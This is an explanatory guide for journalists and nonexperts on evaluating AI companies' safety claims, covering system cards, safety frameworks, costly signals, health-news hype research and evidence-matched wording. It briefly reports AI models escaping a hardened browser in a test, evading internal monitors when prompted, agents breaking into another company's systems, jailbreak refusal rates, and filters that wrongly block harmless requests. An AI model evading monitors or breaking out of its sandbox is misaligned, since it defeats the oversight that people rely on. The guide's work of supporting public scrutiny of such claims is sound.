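# How Journalists and Nonexperts Can Evaluate an AI Company's Safety Claims

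## What AI companies claim about safety, and what outsiders can see

A safety claim is any public statement by an AI company about how dangerous its systems are, how it protects against that danger, or what it will do about it in the future. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other companies that build the most capable general-purpose models make such claims with almost every release, in blog posts, interviews and technical documents that can run past 200 pages. Legislators, customers, investors and reporters have to decide how far to believe these claims, but the companies hold most of the evidence internally. Outsiders can still learn a good deal from the public record if they can tell what kind of statement a company is making and whether a careless company could have made it just as easily.

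### Five kinds of claim

An ability claim is about what a model can or cannot do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its new model GPT-6 Astra was its first to reach the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. A threshold is a level of ability or risk at which a company has said it will add protections or stop. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. OpenAI based the finding on benchmarks and expert-led trials. In one of the trials, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

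Safeguard claims are about the measures that keep a capable model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse, filtering its output or limiting who may use it. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber "jailbreaks", which are attempts to trick a model into giving help it should withhold. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. Both figures cover only the attacks in OpenAI's own collection, so an attacker with a new trick may succeed more often.

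People can easily confuse a model's abilities with its safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explained that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it; organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A reporter who writes that "the model" is safe for general release has described Fable's safeguards, which don't change the underlying model's abilities.

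A procedure claim describes what the company does while it builds and releases a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of Astra, describes monitoring everything that models like Astra do in internal use, including their written reasoning. It also describes a "blocking" evaluation, a test of behaviour that a model must pass before staff may use it. The public cannot observe the monitoring or the test.

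Anthropic has promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Anyone can check whether the reports appear on schedule, but judging their quality is harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one.

The last kind of claim, the governance claim, is about who holds power over decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic changed its rules so that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board, may request an outside review of the risk reports and must approve the company's choice of reviewers. An outsider would want to know whether the trustees have ever used this power.

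One announcement usually mixes several kinds of safety claims, and evidence for one kind does not support the others. For example, a refusal rate of 91.5% is not evidence that a company's internal monitoring works.

### The documents and the actors

Three kinds of document contain most of the detail. A company publishes the first, a system card or model card, when it releases a model. The card describes the model's abilities and safeguards and how it was tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) serves the same purpose under a different name, with chapters on safeguards, dangerous abilities and testing by outsiders.

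A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for, what level of danger makes it act, and what it does then. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that twelve companies had one. All twelve described safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set out conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. These counts date from December 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its framework. A company can also have more than one framework. OpenAI (2026) keeps its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices beyond what the law requires, and in May 2026 added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European rules, so anyone checking OpenAI's conduct against "its framework" needs to specify which one.

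The risk report is a newer kind of document, a periodic argument about how much risk a company's models and practices pose. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out its case on misalignment (models acting on aims their makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims. Claim 3, for instance, is that unnoticed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely", and four separate arguments support it. This layout lets a critic challenge a single step in the case. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research institute, welcomed the reports as a gain in transparency but observed that they still rest largely on the company's own reporting.

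Outside evaluators are people or organizations not employed by the company who test its models or review its practices. One is METR, the nonprofit behind the count of frameworks. METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November, opens with a note on independence: Anthropic did not pay for the work, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR tested the model through the same kind of connection that software developers use and also had some information from Anthropic. These details affect how much weight the findings deserve, but few news stories mention them.

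Governments have testers too, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both have found problems before release that developers then fixed. Their access depends heavily on the companies' consent. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a June 2026 US executive order that asked companies to voluntarily submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release, a period reportedly cut from 90 days because of lobbying. Regulators, unlike these institutes, can enforce rules, and California and the European Union now have some that cover safety frameworks. Campaign groups have neither privileged access nor legal power, so they use the public record to grade companies and press them to change.

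### What stays hidden, and which secrets are fair

The company chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, the public usually cannot learn from the published results the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusion holds outside the test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad findings. Even when a company lets outsiders in, it can influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Several of these authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have a stake in the demand for them, but the problems they list are not hard to confirm from the published record. Governments cannot easily fill these gaps. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found technical expertise concentrated in a handful of companies, with the US government "playing catch-up".

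Even a frank disclosure can be hard for outsiders to evaluate. The Michael Dukakis Institute credited OpenAI with unusually good disclosure about Astra, including facts against its own interest. But OpenAI sets the "Critical" threshold and the scale it belongs to, and judges when it has been reached, and nobody outside can tell how it compares with another company's levels.

Some of the secrecy is legitimate. A full account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon would itself help that person, and companies already hold back such details. Publishing exactly how a filter works would help attackers defeat it, and describing the security around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would help thieves copy them. Companies also keep their training methods private as ordinary trade secrets.

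Concerns about misuse and competition don't justify withholding everything. A weapon-maker would gain nothing, and a competitor very little, from knowing how many days the testers had, whether an evaluator could publish without permission, or which planned tests the company dropped. When a company withholds such facts, it is most likely protecting its reputation. Readers can judge any redaction, the removal of material before the public sees a report, by asking who would be harmed if the passage were printed.

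When disclosure would both help attackers and embarrass the company, as with an unrepaired weakness in a safeguard, readers can also check whether anyone independent has seen the withheld material. Information that should be kept from the public can usually still be shown to someone. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive material to financial auditors and hired security testers under strict terms, and propose the same for AI, with a redacted report for the public and the full one for the board and in some cases the regulator. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has sections on redactions and on external review. A company that calls a passage confidential is in a much better position if it can name an independent person who has read it.

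### How much a sign is worth

Outsiders cannot see the evidence, so they rely on signs such as a system card, an outside test or a delayed release. *Signaling*, an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, quotes a definition under which an action works as a signal when those who have a quality take it more often, or more easily, than those who lack it. The value of a sign therefore depends on how much more often serious companies show it than unserious ones.

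Suppose that out of 200 companies, 100 are serious about safety, meaning they would give up money or time for it. A company picked at random has a 50% chance of being serious. Now suppose 90% of the serious companies show a certain sign, and so do 80% of the unserious ones. Of the 170 companies with the sign, 90 are serious, so a company that shows it has about a 53% chance of being serious, only three points higher than before. If only 20% of the unserious companies showed the sign, the chance would be 90 out of 110, or about 82%.

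| Serious companies with the sign | Unserious companies with the sign | Chance of "serious" if the sign is present | Chance if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| 11% | 1% | 92% | 47% |

The strength of a sign as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. The top and bottom rows both have a difference of ten percentage points, but the rare sign in the bottom row is far stronger evidence because serious companies are eleven times as likely to show it. A sign that nearly every company shows is weak evidence in a company's favor, but the last column shows that its absence in the top row lowers confidence from 50% to 33%.

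Weak signs also add up slowly. Ten 90-to-80 signs, even if fully independent, would raise an observer's confidence to about 76%, which is less than a single 90-to-20 sign would. They are rarely independent, since one communications team may have produced them all. The observer's starting point also matters. A sceptic who begins at 20% and sees the 90-to-20 sign ends at about 53%. Nobody has measured these rates for real AI companies, and the numbers are only a way to be more disciplined about a judgement that people otherwise make by feel.

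California's SB 53, which METR quotes, requires large developers of frontier models to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Since these companies must now have a framework whether or not they take safety seriously, having one is very little evidence that they do, though its contents may still help distinguish serious companies from the rest.

### Costly signals

Often, nothing stops an unserious company from showing the same signs. Brundage and colleagues warn that careful developers bear the expense of safety work while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense". *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses the word "fakeability" for how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for. Political scientists encountered this problem earlier, in relations between states. A government that would gain by bluffing cannot make others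 believe it just by saying it is sincere, and *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* notes that failing to send credible signals can lead to war.

*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It defines these signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if they back down. For judging a company, the useful signals are actions that a firm not serious about safety would lose too much by imitating. The report distinguishes four ways a signal can be costly.

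- **Tying hands.** The sender makes a public commitment and pays later, in reputation, if it retreats. A published pledge to test every model is an example. The price depends on somebody noticing, and on the pledge being as firm as it sounded. Anthropic always kept the right to revise its framework, as a leader of the 2026 rewrite acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".
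- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays at the outset and cannot get the money or time back. The report's examples include large investments in facilities for testing. OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training in 2026 fits here too.
- **Installment costs.** The price falls due in the future, as with a commitment to sustained verification. OpenAI runs monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", and that bill recurs for as long as the monitoring runs.
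- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays up front but can recover some of the cost over time, for instance by investing in models whose workings people can interpret. Overcautious filters have a similar shape. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 the company accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests, an annoyance to paying customers that shrinks as the filters improve.

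OpenAI's pause is some evidence that it takes safety seriously, because the company lost time in a race. But the pause followed an incident in which AI agents running a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A careless company might also have paused after that, for fear of a lawsuit or a repeat, so the pause is probably weaker evidence than one that nothing had forced. Outsiders also know about the pause mainly because OpenAI announced it, and any lost time that nobody else can confirm is only another claim by the company.

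Withholding a product is easier to observe. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. Customers could see that they could not buy it. Anthropic did give selected technology partners access, so it kept some of the benefits of having built the model while giving up the general market.

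Disclosing unflattering results can also hurt a company. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to try. Anthropic reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that, when tested as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. A company interested only in sales would have been tempted to omit these results, so including them makes the documents more believable on those points and somewhat more believable elsewhere.

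The CSET report includes a case study of how companies released large language models. It interprets Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until a rival had released something comparable as a costly signal of restraint. Researchers thought well of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, but the report judges it less successful as a sign of commitment to safety because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key research preview, but the public still judged the company's priorities by that launch. The criticism is more striking because Toner, a co-author of the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time.

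## How safety claims become news, and what science journalism learned about hype

Most people first see a safety claim in a news story, not in a system card, and by then the claim has often changed. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in the company's own collection of cyber jailbreaks. An announcement, which has less room than a technical document, might leave out whose collection it was. A reporter on deadline, working from the announcement, might then write that the model blocks more than 90% of attacks, and an editor who has seen only that draft might write a headline about a model that hackers can't fool. Nobody in this hypothetical example lied, and each change was small, but the headline makes a claim about all attackers when OpenAI tested only the attacks it had collected. Researchers who study health news have spent years working out which of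 these steps distorts claims the most.

### Where exaggeration enters

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that resulted. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the peer-reviewed paper did. The team looked for advice to readers, claims of cause and effect drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from work on animals or cells. They graded causal claims on a seven-step scale, with "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" near the bottom and "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top.

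| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it, if the release did | News stories containing it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause claimed from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal results applied to humans | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Sumner and colleagues found that the odds of a news story exaggerating a causal claim were about 20 times higher when the press release had exaggerated it. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that at least seven in ten of the exaggerated stories followed a release that also exaggerated, although the public tends to blame reporters for hype. Scientists usually approve press releases before they go out, so Sumner and colleagues placed most of the responsibility on the scientists.

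Exaggeration did not clearly increase news coverage either. Of the releases with inflated causal claims, 57% led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that chance could explain. But the sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of about 20 percentage points.

These findings are correlations, and some papers may lead press officers and reporters to make the same mistake independently. That would produce the same pattern even if the reporters never read the releases. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. Exaggerated releases were again linked to exaggerated stories for causal claims (82% of stories, against 16% when the release did not exaggerate) and for animal research (72% against 9%), but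 not for advice. The researchers suspected this was because their definition of exaggeration included advice missing from the paper, such as a press officer's warning not to eat too much chocolate, which is hardly hype. They also cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so it remains unsettled whether hype helps releases get into the news.

An experiment can separate the influence of the press release from that of the paper. For *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), Adams, Challenger and colleagues collected 312 draft releases from nine British press offices before publication and randomly assigned each draft to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may" for a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence stating whether the study could show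 cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a harmless synonym change. The press offices were free to refuse. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories without knowing which group each came from.

The randomised comparison showed only a small effect. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had tried to improve the release's claims, and in 52% when they had not. For the main claims in the text, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences were much larger when the team ignored the random groups and sorted releases by what they contained. Headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time after a well-worded release and 32% of the time after a badly worded one. One in five stories included a caveat about causation when the release had one, compared with fewer than one in a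 hundred when it did not.

The larger figures are again correlational, and careful press offices may differ from careless ones in other ways. The randomised result was probably weak because the offices had already started to write more cautiously. Even without the researchers' help, 82% of the releases' main claims matched the evidence, which left little to improve. So the trial supports a modest causal effect on headlines and is consistent with a bigger one. It also found no sign that caution reduces coverage, since 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had tried to tone down their claims. The press offices' change of habit may have lasted, judging by the title of a follow-up by Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*.

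### Ten questions for a news story

These studies could count exaggeration because each story had a paper to compare it with. HealthNewsReview.org, an American website founded by the journalist Gary Schwitzer, judged stories by what they left out. Two or three trained reviewers graded each story about a treatment, test or product on ten criteria taken from a similar Australian project. *Addressing tensions when popular media and evidence-based care collide* (Schwitzer, 2013) reports the results for 1,854 stories. The percentages below exclude stories to which a criterion did not apply, and the last column gives a counterpart for stories about AI safety.

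| Criterion | Satisfactory | Counterpart for an AI safety claim |
|---|---|---|
| Discusses costs | 30% | What does the safeguard cost users, in money or in wrongly blocked requests? |
| Quantifies benefits | 34% | How much harm does it prevent, in plain numbers? |
| Quantifies harms | 35% | What still gets through? |
| Grasps the quality of the evidence | 39% | Who ran the test, and on what? |
| Compares with alternatives | 43% | How do older and rival models do on the same test? |
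| Uses independent sources, discloses conflicts of interest | 55% | Does anyone without a stake in the company comment? |
| Establishes availability | 76% | Which version can the public use? |
| Avoids disease-mongering | 78% | Does the story inflate the danger? |
| Establishes novelty | 78% | Did a law or an older policy already require this? |
| Does not rely on a news release | 92% | Does the story contain anything the announcement lacked? |

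A slightly larger analysis covered 1,889 stories from April 2006 to May 2013, according to an abstract reproduced by Mount Sinai, the New York hospital group. Most stories failed on the same five points: costs, benefits, harms, evidence and alternatives. About half relied on a single source or hid a source's conflict of interest, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Report smarter* (2014).

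The high score in the last row of the table is less reassuring than it looks, because reviewers graded leniently there. They failed only 120 stories but set aside another 405 as not applicable. A story can also pass by adding one phone call to a press release, even if it omits everything that matters to a patient. The broader pattern does not depend on this team's judgement alone. *Quality of information in news media reports*, a systematic review of 44 studies, estimated that only 40% of reports covered potential harms adequately and 18% covered costs, though with low certainty in the figure for harms.

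Two of the flaws that the reviewers kept finding have close parallels in AI news. One is giving relative numbers without absolute ones. The Center for Health Journalism repeats a Canadian columnist's example of the cancer drug Herceptin, which "cut the death rate by one-third"; the difference between treated and untreated patients was 2% after three years and 4% after four. Similarly, Astra let through 79% fewer jailbreaks than its predecessor but still let through about one in twelve, and a good story gives both figures.

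The other flaw is treating a surrogate marker as if it were the outcome. WebMD reported that beet juice may fight dementia, based on a four-day study of 14 people that never measured dementia. A safety benchmark score is also a surrogate, for harm in the world, and reporters ought to say so however good the benchmark is.

Schwitzer (2024) recalls reporters who used the ten criteria to persuade their editors to keep passages the editors wanted to cut. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that such a list can be useful inside a newsroom. The site reviewed more than 2,600 stories before it closed in 2022 for lack of money, and no equivalent has graded AI coverage on a similar scale.

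### How reporters cover AI

Research on AI news began with complaints about its dependence on industry. *An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 study by Brennen and Nielsen for the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, analysed eight months of coverage in six British outlets. The institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, reports that nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and initiatives, and that 33% were based on industry sources. But the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* gives 33% as the share of individual sources who came from industry. This is a different quantity and fits the study's abstract better, so the press release appears to have misreported the figure.

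The study predates ChatGPT by four years and is now mostly history. In 2022 two Princeton computer scientists drew up a list of errors from more than 50 stories in five publications, a sample size given on their blog, AI Snake Oil. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, show an example of each error but do not count how often it occurs, so the list can help an editor but says little about the press as a whole. Several of the pitfalls bear directly on safety claims:

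- The reporter treats company spokespeople or the researchers who built the system as neutral parties.
- The story reuses the company's own terms instead of describing what the system does.
- A performance figure such as "90% accuracy" appears without the conditions of the test.
- An important limitation comes at the very end, or the story presents the expert who raised it as a "skeptic".

Other entries are out of date. The checklist warns reporters against describing AI systems as acting without human supervision or comparing them with skilled people, because the tools of 2022 worked only in narrow settings. But a reporter covering Astra's breakout from a browser in a trial has to describe a system that took a series of actions on its own. The safer rule now is to report what the system did, on whose instructions and in what setting.

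Later studies found the press less gullible than its reputation suggests. *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three leading American newspapers, found a mostly cautious tone, though stories in which only developers or vendors discussed their own tools were more positive. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports similar findings for newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. Their coverage was more critical than expected but tended to treat the advance of AI as inevitable. *The Many Morals of AI*, published in October 2026, found that North American coverage puts unusual weight on caution, but the difference was much smaller once the analysis accounted for how negative the region's news is in general.

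Coverage can be gloomy without anyone having checked the facts. Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at the Reuters Institute, told Straight Arrow News for *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* that reporters still tend to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny. His comment was an observation, not a measured result, but it is compatible with the newspaper studies, which measured the tone of stories and not whether their claims were true. A newsroom that favors cautionary stories may even repeat a company's warning about its own model as readily as older newsrooms repeated promises. None of these studies compared AI companies' announcements with the documents behind them, as Sumner and colleagues did for universities, so nobody yet knows how often safety claims become exaggerated before they reach a headline.

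In the same article, Marisa Porto, who teaches journalism at the University of North Carolina, says coverage lacks follow-up on whether the product worked and what it changed. Reporters have usually moved on to the next release by the time anyone could answer those questions. Joanna Kao of the Pulitzer Center, an American organisation that funds journalism, made the same point at the March 2026 conference described in the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026). Follow-up may be the easiest way to improve coverage of safety claims. A reporter who writes that a company "will publish" an outside review can put the promised date in a calendar and call the company on that day.

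Current reporting guides are only partly helpful. GIJN's *AI Accountability Reporting Guide*, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network wrote with the Pulitzer Center, divides AI into data, computing power, models and applications, and suggests stories for each. It has no advice on a company's statements about how dangerous its own model is, but it does recommend analysing a model's outputs when its workings are secret. The news site Rest of World did this when it examined 3,000 pictures from an image generator and found crude national stereotypes. A reporter could similarly test a claim about a chatbot's refusals, as long as the test is harmless.

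Columbia Journalism Review's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* advises reporters to find experts in the field where the tool will operate, not just experts in AI. When a company called Social Sentinel said its software could identify students at risk of harming themselves by scanning their social media posts, the Dallas Morning News asked specialists, who explained that nobody can reliably predict suicidal thinking from a single post. The equivalent expert would be a biosecurity specialist for a claim about biological weapons, or someone who defends networks for a living for a claim about hacking.

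### What does not carry over from medicine

The biggest difference is the baseline. Sumner and colleagues could compare a press release with a paper that independent scientists had reviewed. A system card usually has no such reviewers, and the same company writes both the card and the announcement. Comparing the two is still worthwhile because it will show where the announcement exaggerates what the card says, but it can't reveal exaggeration in the card itself. Health papers are also imperfect, as the researchers acknowledged, but people at different organisations normally write the paper and the headline.

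AI products also change faster than evidence about them accumulates. Columbia Journalism Review describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the American company Epic released in 2016. Hundreds of hospitals used it without any independent check until researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 and found that it performed much worse than advertised. Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version a year later. That test came far too late, but the product was still on sale. If a chatbot were first independently tested five years after its release, nobody would still be using the model tested. Companies can also change a model's filters without changing its name, so a story about a safety result needs to give the model's version and the date of the test.

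Health reporters learn to suspect that a company will overstate benefits and play down harms, and most of the ten criteria assume this. An AI company may instead advertise how dangerous its product is, because a model that can break into any computer is also very capable. Reporters who have learned to distrust only good news will miss this kind of hype. The nearest medical parallel is disease-mongering, in which a drug maker exaggerates a condition to sell the treatment.

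### Too dangerous to release

Writers who cover AI disagree about how to treat such warnings. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?*, Jasmine Sun, who writes about Silicon Valley, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes his prediction that half of white-collar jobs will disappear and "isn't making it up as a marketing claim". Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter critical of the industry, replied that the companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you". Both could be right, since a sincere warning can still be good for business. Outsiders can't know for certain what an executive believes, but they can ask what the company gave up by acting on the warning and whether anyone else confirmed the danger.

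The standard example is GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, saying it was concerned about malicious uses such as fake news and impersonation. The Guardian said in its headline that the model "may be too dangerous to release". Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing the work. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so it gave up almost no revenue by withholding the model, but it lost goodwill among researchers who had expected it to be open. The publicity did not hurt OpenAI, and a month later it set up a company that could take investors' money.

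Over the following months, outsiders learned that GPT-2 could write text that people believed, but nobody confirmed that holding back the largest version prevented much harm. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-sized model, made with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI published the original in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the next smaller version, which was already public. This evidence does not prove that the warning was insincere. OpenAI had described its decision as an experiment made under uncertainty, and the phrase "too dangerous to release" was much firmer than anything in its announcement.

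Claude Mythos Preview, the hacking-capable model that Anthropic withheld from general release in April 2026, drew the same accusation. Critics recalled GPT-2 and called the announcement marketing. AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools, objected more specifically that small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased if someone first pointed them to the right piece of code. This weakens the claim that the model was uniquely capable but does not refute it, because finding the right piece of code among millions of lines is a large part of the work.

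Anthropic gave up more than OpenAI had, because it had a large business selling access to its models and rivals were competing for the same customers. But selected partners still got access, and the company later sold a newer model from the same line to everyone as Fable. Anthropic therefore accepted a delay and a smaller market, and it gained whatever prestige comes from owning a model that ordinary customers can't have.

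The outside evidence was also stronger, and it came sooner. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview that same month and reported that it was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulation had no human defenders, so the result does not show that the model could succeed against a well-protected company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had fixed 271 weaknesses that the model helped it find. Mozilla had early access to the model and was not a neutral judge, but Firefox's code is public, so other programmers can inspect the fixes.

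The charge of empty publicity therefore fits Mythos Preview's abilities poorly, but it is harder to judge when applied to the decision about its release. "Too dangerous to release" combines a claim about what a model can do, which outsiders can test, with a judgement about what would happen if everyone had it, which they mostly can't. Reporters can avoid much confusion by writing about the two separately.

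It is also unclear how well warnings of danger work as publicity. The media-measurement firm Carma examined 12,000 articles from 2025, before Mythos Preview. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* puts Anthropic's share of company-level AI coverage at 4%, against 22% for OpenAI, and finds that Anthropic's emphasis on safety had not earned it much more favourable coverage than its rivals received. Carma sells this kind of analysis, and investors, governments and large customers may react to a warning quite differently from the press.

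### Wording that fits the evidence

The health researchers graded verbs, and reporters on AI can do the same with a shorter scale. A claim is asserted if the company has made it without showing evidence. It is documented if the company has published a result with enough detail for a reader to see how the company got it. It is independently confirmed if someone outside the company has tested it and was free to publish a different result. The table applies the scale to OpenAI's claim about jailbreaks, which is documented. The first row is a hypothetical case in which OpenAI published no figures, and the last is a hypothetical outside test with a made-up result.

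| Level | Verbs | Headline | Sentence with its caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserted | says, said | OpenAI says new model resists hackers' tricks | OpenAI says Astra is better at refusing to help hackers, but it has not published the tests behind that statement. |
| Documented | reported, refused (in the company's tests) | New model refused 91.5% of trick requests in OpenAI's tests | Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests in OpenAI's tests, up from 59% for its predecessor; OpenAI chose the requests and ran the tests itself. |
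| Independently confirmed | found, measured | Outside testers find new model refuses most trick requests | Testers who were free to publish without OpenAI's approval found that Astra refused 88% of jailbreaks they had written themselves, in the version on sale in October. |

Naming who tested a system tells readers more than adding "may" to the claim. Bratton and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers did not consistently distinguish between "might increase", "linked to" and "associated with", although these are on different steps of the research scale. Most readers are therefore likely to miss fine differences in hedging. "Astra may resist hackers" also leaves out the most useful fact, which is who says so.

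Some verbs imply a judgment about whether a statement is true. "Reveals", "admits" and "confirms" all imply that it is, so a journalist who writes in a headline that a company "admits" its model is dangerous has accepted the claim. "Claims" hints that the company is lying. "Says" is dull but nearly always the right choice. Adjectives such as "safe" and "secure" are incomplete unless the journalist specifies what the model is safe against and for whom.

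A caveat belongs in the same sentence as the number it qualifies, or in the next one. In their trial, Adams and colleagues added caveats to press releases at the earliest point where they fitted the text. Almost no story carried a caveat that its press release lacked, so a reporter who waits for the company to supply one will usually print none. Headlines need separate attention because the person who writes them has often read neither the release nor the system card. The reporter can send the editor a suggested headline and note any word that must stay, such as "OpenAI's" in "OpenAI's tests".

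Warnings need the same treatment as reassurances. On the day of the announcement, "Anthropic says its new model is too good at hacking to release" was a fair headline. A reporter who had read the system card could write that, in Anthropic's tests, the model had found serious software flaws. After the British institute published its results, a reporter could leave the company out: "Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, government testers found, though nobody was defending the network."

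## Breaking an announcement into claims that can be checked

A reporter has to work out what a claim is before choosing a verb to report it, and companies often make that difficult. A long safety post may mix a figure that someone could test tomorrow with a promise too vague for any event to contradict, and readers can easily trust the whole post as much as its most precise number. The first step is therefore to copy out the statements one at a time and ask what would have to happen for each to be wrong.

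### Three questions

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, proposes three questions. What exactly is the company claiming? What did it test? Does the test support the claim?

The first step is to separate what a test can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. A high score on a maths exam is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Safety is also an abstraction, so when a company calls its model safe, the reader needs to find out what narrower property the company measured.

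Salaudeen and colleagues use GPQA as their main example. It is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. Some developers have cited high scores as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. The researchers find that a high score mostly supports a much narrower claim, that the model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weak evidence of ability in specialised science generally, because the test leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions, and it largely fails as evidence of general reasoning. They call their own grading subjective, but anyone can repeat the exercise by examining the questions, without inside knowledge of the model.

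The guide focuses on claims about ability, but its method also works for claims about risk. There, companies often overreach in the opposite direction, concluding from a poor score that a model is harmless. Suppose a company gives its model a written exam on dangerous viruses, the model does badly, and the company announces that the model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon. The exam measured recall, not whether the model could talk a beginner through a laboratory procedure or use a search tool to look up facts it could not recall.

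A claim may still be true when the answer to the last question is no. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophe was very unlikely to result from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of how its own staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging such things about themselves. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A story saying that METR backed Anthropic would have been right that METR agreed with the conclusion, but would have misrepresented its view of the report.

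### The parts of a checkable claim

The three questions work best on a claim specific enough to test. "Our new model is much safer against misuse" is too vague, and a reader can find what is missing by asking for five things.

- Which model? The answer should include the version and the filters around it, as the case of Fable and Mythos shows.
- Which danger? A model that refuses to help with viruses may still help with burglary.
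- Compared with what? "Safer" might mean safer than last year's model, a rival's model or the same model without its filters.
- By what date? For a result, this is the day of the test. For a promise, it is the deadline.
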